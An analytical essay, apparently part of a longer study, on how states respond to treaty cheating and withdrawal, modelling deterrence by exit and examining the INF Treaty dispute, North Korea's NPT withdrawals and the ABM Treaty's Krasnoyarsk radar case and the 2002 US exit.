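If the collapse leads to an arms race that the cheat dreads (w = 4), it loses 216 by cheating, so the threat to leave deters it. If the cheat would rather have no treaty (w = 12), it gains 168, partly because its partner leaves. The break-even point is w = 8.5. The threat therefore deters only a cheat that would be worse off without the treaty. Here it must be worse off by more than 1.5 a month, to cancel what it gained before detection.

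With w at 4, cheating becomes worthwhile once detection takes more than 30 months. It is also worthwhile when fewer than 24 months of the treaty remain, because the penalty has too little time to build up. Notice periods help the cheat too. If the injured party must keep complying for six months after giving notice, the cheat earns 16 a month for 18 months instead of 12, and the break-even value of w falls from 8.5 to about 7.4.

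All of this assumes that the injured party leaves, which it will do only if leaving is better for it than staying. By staying, it may keep inspections, data, the other side's compliance with the remaining rules and the goodwill of allies who like the treaty. Leaving lets it build a weapon that it may not want or have ready. If the cheat expects its partner to stay whatever happens, it gains 16 a month for the whole term and ends up 360 ahead, and the value of w no longer matters.

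The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a long-standing sceptic of arms control, claims that the United States is typically unwilling to confront violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and that it keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. American policy towards Russia's missile violation, described below, supports this claim only in part. The United States stayed in the treaty for years after accusing Russia, but it eventually left.

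### What two published models add

Coe and Vaynman's model also uses the loss of the deal as the penalty for cheating. One state is tempted to arm, and the other can watch it and respond by arming too or by going to war. If the two make a deal and the second state detects cheating, both go back to the world without a deal. The deal can hold without inspectors if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

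Here λ is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the other side detects the arming if it has not yet succeeded. W is the arming state's expected payoff once it has the weapon, V is its payoff if the deal collapses, and k is the cost of arming. S is the surplus, the total value the two sides save by having a deal, and δ discounts future payoffs. The left-hand side is the largest reward the other state can offer for restraint, multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right-hand side is the temptation to cheat.

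The only penalty in this model is a return to the situation without a treaty, which Iklé thought too weak. It works here because detection can be quick and because the deal avoids the cost of an arms race, so both sides have something to lose. Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however fast one side could build the weapon and however slowly the other could respond. A cheat caught at once would gain no more than it could have without a deal. Iklé's bet, in which the cheat may win and can never lose, requires a fair chance that the cheating will go unnoticed for some time.

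If w exceeds c for a state in the calculation above, the treaty does not offer it enough to stay. The other side can raise c through concessions, as far as the surplus allows. A government facing a violator that would prefer no treaty could therefore offer better terms as well as threaten to leave. In the model, concessions are easy to divide and make, but a government accused of rewarding a cheat would find them hard to defend at home.

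Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control deals are rare because inspections reveal too much. Iraq blocked inspectors in the 1990s even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. The sites included Saddam Hussein's palaces, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons. Refusing inspections is therefore weaker evidence of cheating than it seems, and a state that leaves a treaty because a partner refused them may be punishing a partner that had complied.

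*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) studies a milder kind of exit, the escape clause, and how large the penalty for using it should be. In the model, each government faces unpredictable political pressure to break a trade deal. If it would gain less from breaking the deal than it would lose from the penalty, it complies. If the gain is larger and the penalty is bearable, it uses the clause. If the penalty is too high, a big enough shock makes it abandon the deal for good. If the penalty is too low, states use the clause constantly and the deal means little.

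The evidence comes from trade. Under GATT, the postwar trade agreement, a government using the main escape clause had to compensate the exporters it hurt or accept retaliation. Governments used that clause only 150 times between 1950 and 1994, but they used the less burdensome rules against dumping more than 2,000 times after 1970. In the negotiations that created the World Trade Organization, governments made the escape clause less burdensome by barring retaliation for the first three years of each use.

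Rosendorff and Milner observe that the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and most of the agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks have no escape clause. They suggest that leaders face fewer surprises at home over weapons than over trade, partly because the military helps to negotiate such treaties. Even if they are right, arms control treaties are exposed to other shocks, such as a third country building the banned weapon. Without an escape clause, a government under such pressure can comply, cheat in secret or leave.

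Copying the trade model would still be difficult, because a government can remove a tariff later, but engineers who have tested a missile keep what they learned. A state that took a temporary exception would have to compensate for that knowledge, for instance by accepting extra inspections or allowing the other side a matching exception.

### The INF Treaty, from accusation to exit

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional, and by 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 of them. Missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft stayed legal.

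Inspections were the hardest part of the negotiations, as Coe and Vaynman recount. Satellites could easily lose track of the missiles, which travelled on mobile launchers. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place, and Moscow refused. American officials later concluded that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and other secrets. The second round limited intrusive access to one production facility, where a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing details of other missiles. Soviet leaders decided that their generals were mainly hiding waste and incompetence.

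The inspection rights ended in 2001 after thirteen years. Each side then relied on its own satellites and spies to watch weapons that the negotiators had thought were too hard to track that way.

In July 2014 the United States formally accused Russia of testing a banned ground-launched cruise missile. American officials had raised the matter privately in 2013 and reportedly dated the first tests to 2008. Some people in Washington called for immediate withdrawal from the treaty. The Carnegie Endowment (2014) argued that a hasty withdrawal would hurt American and allied security more than it would punish Russia, and recommended a proportionate response that would deny Moscow any benefit from the missile.

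The Obama administration stayed in the treaty and sought talks with Russia. Russia denied the charge and made three of its own: that American target missiles resembled banned ones, that armed drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile, and that the launchers at a missile defence site in Romania could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. Ryan reviewed both sides' compliance in *After the INF Treaty* (2017) and thought the United States was on the verge of violating the treaty, if it had not already done so. The Special Verification Commission met in November 2016, for the first time in thirteen years, and again in December 2017, but resolved none of the accusations.

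By then Russia had begun to deploy the missile, which it called the 9M729 and NATO called the SSC-8. In December 2017 the Trump administration restricted exports to two Russian companies involved in making it and started research on an American ground-launched missile, which the treaty allowed as long as the missile wasn't tested. The US government says it raised the violation with Russia more than thirty times.

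The United States kept much of its evidence secret until late in the dispute. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, publicly explained how Russia had concealed the missile's range. The treaty let a state test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land, at any distance. Russia flew the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and then over shorter distances from a mobile one, so each set of tests looked lawful by itself.

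President Trump had already announced in October 2018 that he intended to leave. On 4 December Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to return to full and verifiable compliance. NATO's foreign ministers endorsed the finding the same day. In January the Russian army showed journalists and foreign officials what it said was the missile's launch container and said the missile had a range of 480 kilometres. American officials stayed away, arguing that nobody could judge a missile's range from a display.

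On 2 February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal from the INF Treaty and suspended its obligations, so it did not have to comply during the notice period. Russia suspended the treaty in response. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019, and sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that flew more than 500 kilometres.

Russia then promised not to deploy missiles of the banned range unless American ones appeared in the same regions. NATO dismissed the offer because Russia had already deployed the 9M729. Moscow maintained that the missile's range was legal, but in October 2020 President Putin offered to keep it out of European Russia if NATO took matching steps. In April 2024 the US Army took a launcher able to fire Tomahawks to the Philippines for an exercise, and in July Washington announced plans to station such missiles in Germany from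 2026. That November Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. On 4 August 2025 the Russian Foreign Ministry said Russia no longer considered itself bound by its promise, and blamed American deployments.

Russia never removed the disputed missile. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, told Reuters that Russian forces had been firing it at Ukraine. According to a Ukrainian military source, one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres, two and a half times the range Russia had claimed.

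### The case for and against leaving

The best argument for the withdrawal is that the United States was the only party still keeping the treaty's central rule. Russia had the missile, while the treaty still kept the United States from building an equivalent. This is the position of the undetected cheat in the calculation, except that Russia's cheating was now known. Almost five years of talks and export controls had not changed this. The treaty also left out China, which had built a large force of missiles in the banned range, so American commanders in Asia wanted to leave for reasons unrelated to Russia. Supporters could also argue that tolerating one violation encourages others.

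One objection is that Russia may have wanted the treaty to end. In 2007 Putin had complained that it barred Russia from missiles that other countries, including some of Russia's neighbours, were building. If he still thought so, the treaty's collapse was worth closer to 12 than to 4 to Russia, and the United States was offering Russia something it wanted by threatening to leave. Its withdrawal also made it the state that formally ended the treaty, and Russia could then build the missiles openly and in any number.

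Delay weakened the penalty further. In August 2019 the United States had no missile of its own to deploy, and no ally had agreed to host one. Almost five years passed before the United States sent a launcher abroad. In 1983, NATO began stationing new American missiles in Western Europe after the first round of talks stalled, and Moscow returned to negotiate with those missiles in place. In 2019 Russia had little reason to expect a similar deployment soon.

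The American withdrawal failed as a penalty, since it didn't remove the missile and did Russia little harm in the first years. It is easier to defend as a refusal to keep observing a rule that the other side had broken. Suspension alone would have freed the United States from that rule from February 2019, while leaving a treaty for Russia to return to. Russia probably would not have returned, though, because the United States demanded that it destroy every 9M729 and its launchers, and Moscow did not admit that the missile broke any rule.

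## North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In North Korea's case the accused state withdrew, whereas in the INF dispute the accuser did. North Korea is the only state that has announced its withdrawal from the NPT, and it did so twice, in March 1993 and January 2003. Both announcements came within weeks of a demand for cooperation from the IAEA's Board of Governors, the group of member states that supervises the agency.

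### The plutonium dispute and the first notice

North Korea joined the NPT on 12 December 1985. The Soviet Union had reportedly made this a condition for supplying power reactors, which it never delivered. The treaty gives a new member eighteen months to bring a safeguards agreement into force, but North Korea kept setting political conditions, and its agreement did not enter into force until 10 April 1992, nearly five years late (Fischer 1997, *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*).

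In May 1992 North Korea sent the IAEA its first inventory of nuclear material. Until then the agency had officially known only of a Soviet-supplied research reactor and a small test assembly. The inventory also listed a home-built 5-megawatt reactor at Yongbyon, two much larger reactors under construction, and a "radiochemical laboratory", which was a reprocessing plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. North Korea showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium and said it had extracted all of it in a single operation in 1990.

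The inspectors' samples contradicted North Korea's account of its plutonium. The make-up of plutonium and of the waste left over from extracting it depends on how long the fuel spent in the reactor, so plutonium and waste from the same operation should match. According to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the plutonium did not match the waste or the fuel history that North Korea had given. The IAEA concluded that there had been several operations and therefore more plutonium than North Korea had declared, but it could not tell whether the difference was grams or the kilograms needed for a warhead.

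Waste from the earlier operations could have settled the matter. The United States gave the IAEA satellite pictures of two undeclared buildings that looked like waste stores, which North Korea had tried to hide with trees and camouflage. IAEA officials visited one of the sites in September 1992 and saw what appeared to be a one-storey building, but later learned that it had a level below ground. North Korea refused further visits, saying that both sites were military and that the agency had no business using another country's intelligence.

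On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, asked for a special inspection in North Korea. The agency had never before invoked this procedure, which covers places outside routine inspections. The Board backed him on 25 February, and on 12 March North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the NPT. Blix replied the same day that the safeguards agreement would bind North Korea until the notice took effect. Four days later North Korea said it could not receive the inspectors.

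The Board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April and reported it to the Security Council. On 11 May the Council passed a resolution by thirteen votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining, that called on North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty. On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, North Korea agreed in talks with the United States to suspend it for as long as North Korea considered necessary.

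### The Agreed Framework and its collapse

The suspension did not settle the dispute over inspections. In May 1994 North Korea hastily unloaded the fuel from the 5-megawatt reactor, destroying most of the evidence of how much plutonium it might have made. On 10 June the IAEA Board cut off all non-medical technical assistance, and three days later North Korea left the agency. The United States proposed sanctions in the Security Council, North Korea repeated that sanctions would mean war, and American officials considered bombing the reactor site. Former President Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang on 17 June and returned with an offer to negotiate.

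The talks produced the Agreed Framework, which the two governments signed on 21 October 1994. Its main terms were:

- North Korea would freeze its three home-built reactors, its fuel plant and the reprocessing plant, and eventually dismantle them. The IAEA would monitor the freeze.
- An American-led consortium would supply two light-water reactors of 1,000 megawatts each, at a cost of about $4 billion, with 2003 as the target date.
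- The United States would arrange deliveries of heavy fuel oil to make up for the energy lost through the freeze.
- Both governments would ease trade restrictions and move towards diplomatic relations, and Washington would give formal assurances against the threat or use of nuclear weapons.
- North Korea would remain a party to the NPT. It would come into full compliance with its safeguards agreement before the consortium delivered key nuclear components.

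Critics in the United States complained that North Korea was being paid to stop doing what it had promised never to do. Under the agreement, IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon for eight years and confirmed that the plants there produced no plutonium. But the agreement put off the question that had started the crisis, because the IAEA would have to wait at least five years to see the two waste sites.

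By 2002 the delay was leading to a second confrontation. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) estimates that verifying the 1992 inventory would take three to four years, and the consortium planned to deliver the first key components in mid-2005. For verification to finish by then, North Korea would have had to open its records and sites between mid-2001 and mid-2002, but it had not even agreed to discuss the work.

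A different accusation ended the framework. In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted to James Kelly, an assistant secretary of state, that they had a programme to enrich uranium for weapons. North Korea later denied having said so. Making a bomb from enriched uranium requires neither a reactor nor a reprocessing plant, so the monitors at Yongbyon would not have seen such a programme. The consortium suspended the oil deliveries, starting with the December shipment.

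North Korea then undid the freeze within weeks. It announced on 12 December that it was restarting its plants, began cutting the IAEA's seals and disabling its cameras on 22 December, and ordered the inspectors out on 27 December. On 6 January 2003 the Board called on it to cooperate urgently. Four days later North Korea announced that its withdrawal from the NPT would take effect the next day. Its UN ambassador, Pak Gil Yon, told reporters that his country did not intend to produce nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference by Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2003). The Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Week in Review 10 January, 2003* (2003) reported that North Korea also said it might reverse the decision if the United States resumed the oil supplies.

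### Whether one day's notice was enough

Article X requires three months' notice. North Korea argued in 2003 that it had served all but one day of that period in 1993 and owed only the last day. It had some grounds for this, because the June 1993 agreement, a joint statement with the United States, described the withdrawal as suspended, not cancelled. Ahlstrom also describes the 2003 announcement as the end of a ten-year moratorium. On a literal reading, the other parties had known of North Korea's notice for almost ten years.

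The argument against North Korea's claim that it could resume its 1993 notice is stronger. The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice before it takes effect, but neither the Convention nor the NPT provides for suspending a notice and resuming it years later. If a state could do that, any member could use up all but one day of the three-month notice period in a quiet year, then withdraw on a day's warning in a crisis. North Korea had also promised in the Agreed Framework to remain a party, which is hard to reconcile with a notice that was still pending. The reasons given in the 1993 notice also could not cover American policy in 2002.

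Lawyers disagree about what follows if the notice was too short. Under Helfer's general rule, a state that ignores the conditions of a withdrawal clause remains a member. Kirgis (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, argued two weeks after the announcement that the three months' notice might be a promise rather than a condition of leaving. In that case, North Korea would have left at once and, at least in theory, owed reparation to any state harmed by the lack of warning.

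Most observers took a position between these two. They treated the January announcement as a fresh notice that would take effect on 10 April 2003. *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* (du Preez and Potter, 2003) calls this the generally held view. It is the most sensible reading, because North Korea plainly meant to leave and the other members were entitled to three months' notice. On this reading, the one-day argument, even if it was wrong, affected only those three months. During that time North Korea restarted the 5-megawatt reactor, which American officials confirmed on 27 February, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Chronology*.

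### Whether anyone could judge the reasons

In March 1993 North Korea gave two main reasons for leaving the treaty. The United States and South Korea had resumed a joint military exercise called Team Spirit, which North Korea regarded as a rehearsal for nuclear war, and the IAEA Board had demanded access to military sites based on American intelligence that North Korea called fabricated. North Korea also said that the United States still kept nuclear weapons in South Korea, although Washington had announced their withdrawal.

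North Korea's stated reasons for withdrawing in 2003 were American hostility, President George W. Bush's inclusion of the country in an "axis of evil", and the threat of a pre-emptive nuclear strike. Its public statement and its letter to the other parties both contained reasons, although George Bunn, a negotiator of the NPT, and John Rhinelander, a legal adviser on the first strategic arms talks, suggested that it felt no need to give any (*NPT Withdrawal*).

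The complaint about nuclear threats at least concerned the subject matter of the treaty, as Article X requires. It also had some basis, since in December 2001 an American review of nuclear policy had named North Korea as a possible target. IEER's *Compliance Assessment of North Korean and U.S. Obligations Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty* treats this as a violation of the Agreed Framework, under which Washington had promised assurances against such threats.

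Several facts count against North Korea's good faith, however:

- Both notices followed quickly on resolutions of the IAEA Board, by fifteen days in 1993 and by four days in 2003. A demand for inspections is how the treaty is supposed to work, so it can hardly be an extraordinary event that justifies leaving.
- North Korea said that it would not build nuclear weapons. If that was true, leaving did nothing to protect it from an American nuclear attack. It only freed North Korea from inspections.
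- North Korea had deterred an invasion for decades with conventional forces and with chemical and biological threats to Seoul, as Ford, in *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal*, points out. He was a senior American non-proliferation official until 2021.

None of this makes the withdrawal invalid under the treaty's terms. Kirgis, like Chayes, reads Article X as leaving the decision to the departing state. He allows that customary law may require the state to decide in good faith, but the NPT doesn't assign anyone to check this. The Security Council did not order North Korea to remain a party until the disputes about its compliance were resolved, though Bunn and Rhinelander's *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT* (2005) argues that it could have used its Charter powers to do so.

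### Whether North Korea is still a party

The NPT's three depositaries, the United States, Britain and Russia, issued no statement on whether North Korea had left. UN documents continued to list North Korea as a party, with a note that its status was uncertain. At the 2005 review conference, which the parties hold every five years, the chair held North Korea's name plate aside. Ford calls this a "dispiriting diplomatic charade" and explains that displaying the plate would have implied that North Korea was still a member, while throwing it away would have implied that the withdrawal was valid.

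The International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT* suggests why governments preferred not to decide whether North Korea had left the treaty. If North Korea came back, it would be convenient never to have recorded an official withdrawal. Accepting the exit would have forced members to choose between punishing a state for using its right under Article X and doing nothing, which would make it look acceptable to prepare a weapons programme and then leave. It would also have created a new kind of nuclear-armed state, one that had left the treaty after promising not to build nuclear weapons.

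North Korea's membership in the treaty probably ended by 10 April 2003. The argument that it is still a party rests on an alleged defect in its withdrawal notice and on the principle that a state should not escape a breach by leaving. But any defect in the notice was cured after three months, and Article X does not bar violators from withdrawing. In 2004 Germany proposed that the parties agree to deny the right of withdrawal to a state in breach, which suggests that they had not already done so.

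Diplomats have continued to avoid the question of whether North Korea has left the NPT. In September 2005 North Korea promised, in a joint statement with five other governments, to return to the treaty, which implies that it had left. In October 2006 the Security Council demanded that it both retract its announcement of withdrawal and return to the treaty, wording consistent with either view. But in May 2026 North Korea's UN ambassador, Kim Song, said that it was "not bound by the NPT in any case" (Gokmen 2026, *North Korea says it's not bound to any treaty on non-proliferation*).

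### Why the safeguards agreement ended too

North Korea's departure from the IAEA in 1994 did not release it from inspections, because its duty to accept them came from its safeguards agreement, not from membership of the agency. Leaving the NPT would end that duty, because under Article 26 the safeguards agreement stayed in force only while North Korea was a party to the treaty.

NPT safeguards exist to verify a state's treaty obligations, so once those obligations end, inspectors have nothing to verify. North Korea also had a 1977 safeguards agreement that did not depend on the NPT, since the country signed it eight years before joining the treaty. But that agreement covered only the Soviet-supplied research reactor and the test assembly, not the 5-megawatt reactor or the reprocessing plant.

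So a single notice could end both the ban on nuclear weapons and the means of detecting them. This was a drafting choice, and the standard agreement that other non-nuclear members of the NPT have signed uses the same wording.

### What the IAEA and the Security Council did

On 12 February 2003 the IAEA's Board found North Korea in "further non-compliance" and reported the case to the Security Council for the second time. The Board could do little more on its own. It had already stopped most technical assistance in 1994, and it could not suspend North Korea's membership rights because North Korea was no longer a member.

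The Security Council received the withdrawal letter on 10 January. Its permanent members consulted for several weeks, and China and Russia objected to any role for the Council. On 8 April China blocked a statement criticising North Korea, saying it would "complicate" diplomacy. The Council met behind closed doors the next day, one day before the withdrawal is usually considered to have taken effect. Its president, Adolfo Aguilar Zinser of Mexico, told reporters that members had expressed concern and would follow developments.

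China was the main obstacle in both crises. According to Bunn and Rhinelander, the other permanent members of the Security Council and most of the elected ones seemed ready in 1993 to demand that North Korea neither make nuclear weapons nor leave the treaty, but China's opposition reduced the resolution to a request for inspections. They believe that China wanted to push the United States into negotiating. Ford's harsher explanation is that Beijing and Moscow tolerate the spread of nuclear weapons when it mainly threatens the United States and its allies. China's conduct fits the first explanation better. It hosted talks from April 2003, which grew that August into six-party talks with North Korea, South Korea, Japan, Russia and the United States, and it voted for sanctions after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon.

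Other governments also had reasons for caution. The United States got the matter onto the agenda but did not press for action. It had invaded Iraq three weeks earlier, and the Council was bitterly divided over the war. Pakistan, then an elected member, had never joined the NPT, and some reports linked it to North Korea's uranium programme. North Korea was again warning that it would treat sanctions as a declaration of war, and Seoul lay within range of its artillery.

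The Council took no action on the withdrawal, even after North Korea declared in February 2005 that it had nuclear weapons. In July 2006 the Council adopted a resolution in response to missile launches, but did not invoke Chapter VII of the Charter, under which it can impose binding sanctions. North Korea tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006. Five days later, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1718 under Chapter VII, three years and eight months after the IAEA's second referral. The resolution imposed embargoes on some goods and equipment and ordered North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons.

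### What the withdrawal changed

The table sets the legal position beside what was happening at Yongbyon. It assumes that the withdrawal was valid from 10 April 2003.

| | End of December 2002 | From 10 April 2003 | After Resolution 1718 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty not to build nuclear weapons | Yes, under the NPT | None under the NPT | Yes, by order of the Security Council |
| Duty to accept inspection of the plutonium plants | Yes, under the safeguards agreement | None | Yes, by order of the Security Council |
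| IAEA inspectors at the site | Ordered out | None | None until 2007, when North Korea readmitted them for a time |
| The plutonium programme | Freeze over, seals cut | Reactor running again | Weapon tested |

Legally, withdrawal ended North Korea's future duties under the treaty. ESIL's *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?* says withdrawal is attractive to Iran because it would deprive Iran's opponents of their main legal argument and put Iran in the same position as Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. North Korea had this advantage for only three and a half years. Since October 2006, UN Security Council orders have forbidden what the treaty used to forbid, and North Korea cannot withdraw from them by giving notice.

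The withdrawal changed very little. North Korea had expelled the inspectors and lifted the freeze before it announced its withdrawal, and the alleged uranium programme had developed while it was still a member. Mohamed ElBaradei, Blix's successor, told the Board on 6 January 2003 that the country had been in "chronic non-compliance" since 1993. The Council had imposed no sanctions in that time.

North Korea could therefore probably have built its weapon without leaving. China's preference for talks, the war in Iraq and the danger to Seoul would have restrained the Council just as much if North Korea had stayed in the treaty and kept the inspectors out. Staying would, however, have let the Board go on reporting new breaches of the safeguards agreement. The 2006 test would also have violated the treaty's central promise, which would have embarrassed a government that wanted China's protection,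 though the test brought sanctions even though North Korea had left.

Leaving the treaty helped North Korea mainly in bargaining. Its 1993 notice of withdrawal had led to direct talks with Washington and eventually to the offer of two reactors. After 2003 it could offer to return to the treaty, a concession it could not have made as a member, and it did so in the 2005 joint statement.

The notice period in Article X could not have helped much in 2003, even if North Korea had observed it in full, because inspections had already ended when the notice arrived. The clearest signal for the Council came on 22 December 2002, nineteen days before the withdrawal, when North Korea cut the seals.

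## The ABM Treaty and the US exit of 2002

Seven months before North Korea's second withdrawal notice, the United States completed its withdrawal from a different treaty, the ABM Treaty of 1972. People often confuse responding to a violation with leaving a treaty, but the ABM Treaty's history shows that they are separate decisions. The United States confronted a clear Soviet violation from 1983 to 1989 while remaining in the treaty. When it left in 2002, it did not accuse Russia of any violation.

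### What the treaty limited and where complaints went

The treaty deliberately kept both countries open to nuclear attack. If neither could shield itself from missiles, neither could hope to strike first and survive the retaliation, and neither needed to keep adding missiles to get through the other's defences. The treaty therefore let each side defend only two areas, at least 1,300 kilometres apart, with no more than 100 interceptors at each (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017). A 1974 protocol cut this to one area. The treaty also banned any base for a nationwide defence, and any missile defence system at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers.

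Radars were the most important thing to monitor for cheating. The large radars that guide interceptors take years to build, so a country preparing a nationwide defence would have to start with them, and the work would be visible to satellites. But early-warning radars, which both sides wanted to keep, look much the same. The treaty therefore required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country's territory and face outward, where they could detect an attack but were badly placed to direct a defence of the interior.

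Complaints went to the Standing Consultative Commission, where each government had a commissioner, an executive officer and a delegation. The commission normally met twice a year and could not impose penalties. According to a US government history of the treaty hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, every early American complaint ended with the Soviet Union either stopping the activity or giving an explanation that satisfied Washington. A private forum like this suits misunderstandings, because either side can explain itself or quietly stop. It works less well once a government has spent heavily on something too big to hide.

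### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In July 1983 an American satellite found a huge radar under construction near the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site*. It stood more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across 4,600 kilometres of Soviet territory. Moscow said the radar would track objects in space, which the treaty allowed from any location. American officials rejected this because, according to the US State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313*, the antenna was angled to watch the horizon, which suits a radar looking for missiles, and the site filled a large gap in the Soviet early-warning network.

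Some Soviet officials knew the Americans were right. In December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, who worked on arms control for the Communist Party's Central Committee, wrote in an internal note that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because its antenna faced inland. The National Security Archive has published the note.

The Soviet Union seems to have put the Krasnoyarsk radar at an unlawful site to save money. *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), written for Arms Control Wonk by the American arms control analyst Michael Krepon, draws on a memoir by two former Soviet experts to explain the choice. A lawful site near Norilsk, in the Arctic, had severe weather and no roads or power. The defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, and the General Staff preferred the cheaper inland site and adopted space tracking as the cover story. William Webster, the director of the CIA, had guessed much the same in 1988, although American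 intelligence agencies disagreed about whether the radar could also direct interceptors.

### Why Washington did not declare a material breach

By 1988 nobody in Washington seriously disputed the violation. President Ronald Reagan had announced it, and the House of Representatives had voted 416 to 0 that the radar broke the treaty. The remaining question was whether to declare the violation a material breach at the treaty's five-year review, due by October. According to a staff paper attached to Powell's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, the finding of a violation already allowed the United States to respond in any way that stayed within the treaty's limits. It had to declare a material breach before it could suspend any of the treaty's provisions.

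Reagan's advisers argued about the declaration on 6 July, according to the US State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*. Frank Carlucci, the defence secretary, supported it, saying that the radar violated a central part of the treaty and that no later president would act if Reagan did not. Edwin Meese, the attorney general, argued that the Soviet decision in October 1987 to stop construction did not undo the violation.

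Max Kampelman, an arms negotiator, replied that "material breach" were magic words that would signal an intention to withdraw, which he believed nobody wanted. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, held that an unfinished radar could not be a material breach. American officials took their definition of a breach from the Vienna Convention, but Paul Nitze, who had helped to negotiate the ABM Treaty, feared that the Convention's procedures for disputed breaches would tie up the United States for years.

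William Graham, the president's science adviser, openly favoured leaving. He thought the treaty held back American technology more than Soviet technology, and that the prospect of an unrestrained American programme would frighten Moscow into removing the radar. George Shultz, the secretary of state, objected by cable that the Soviet Union was better placed to deploy defences in the near term. The deterrent value of a threat to leave depends on which side would lose more if the treaty collapsed, and the two men disagreed about that.

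The government had no response ready. No agency had proposed suspending any part of the treaty, and the Pentagon had no weapon or programme it wanted to present as the answer. The State Department's legal adviser warned that if the United States declared a breach and then did nothing, it might lose, politically, its right to act later. This was the problem Iklé had described, since the detection was beyond doubt and officials were still asking how to respond.

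Reagan accepted a compromise that Powell, his national security adviser, had recommended in a second memorandum. He decided not to declare a material breach before or during the review, but to warn Moscow that he might do so afterwards. He also told the Pentagon to work out proportionate responses. The review took place in Geneva from 24 to 31 August 1988 and settled nothing. In its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988), the US government repeated that it would conclude no agreement on strategic weapons or space defences while the radar stood.

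### How the radar came down

American negotiators demanded that the Soviet Union demolish the radar's buildings and blow up their foundations. They refused to let it trade the site for the American radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England, which Moscow said were also illegal.

In July 1988 the Soviet government offered to dismantle the radar if the United States promised to observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. Foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze later told American officials that an agreed period of non-withdrawal would still resolve the issue, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. He also suggested turning the site into an international space centre. Moscow was offering to correct a violation if the United States temporarily gave up its right to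 withdraw. Washington refused because the promise would have kept the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's programme for missile defences partly based in space, within the treaty's limits for a decade.

In a letter to President George H. W. Bush in September 1989, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, dropped the conditions. On 23 October Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had openly violated the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). He said the country's leaders had needed time to learn the whole truth, which is hard to reconcile with Katayev's note from almost three years earlier. Demolition had begun by May 1990, and the two countries signed the START treaty on strategic weapons in July 1991.

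Linkage helped get the radar removed. Shevardnadze told the parliament that removing it would save the ABM Treaty and open the way to START. But Gorbachev wanted START for his own reasons, and construction had already stopped, so American pressure was pushing a government that was already moving in the right direction, and it still took six years. Graham had probably judged Moscow's fears correctly, given what the Soviet Union was willing to concede for a promise not to withdraw. But acting on the threat would have been a mistake, because the radar would have become legal if the United States had left in 1988.

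### The notice of December 2001

Over the next decade American concern shifted from Moscow to smaller states. North Korea fired a long-range rocket over Japan in August 1998, and in 1999 Congress made it national policy to deploy a defence of the whole country as soon as the technology allowed. The ABM Treaty prohibited such a defence. President George W. Bush's administration pressed Russia to leave the treaty jointly with the United States, but President Putin refused.

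On 13 December 2001 Bush announced that the United States was withdrawing because the treaty hindered its efforts to protect Americans from missile attack by terrorists or hostile states. The same day, the United States delivered notes to the Soviet successor states Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, after the six months' notice that Article XV required.

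The notes gave these grounds:

- Since 1972 a number of states and other groups had acquired weapons of mass destruction or were trying to.
- Some of them were prepared to use such weapons against the United States, as events had "recently" shown.
- Several states were developing long-range ballistic missiles that could deliver them.

The United States concluded that it had to develop, test and deploy defences for its territory, its forces abroad and its allies. It did not allege any Soviet or Russian violation, and it called its relationship with Russia "cooperative rather than adversarial".

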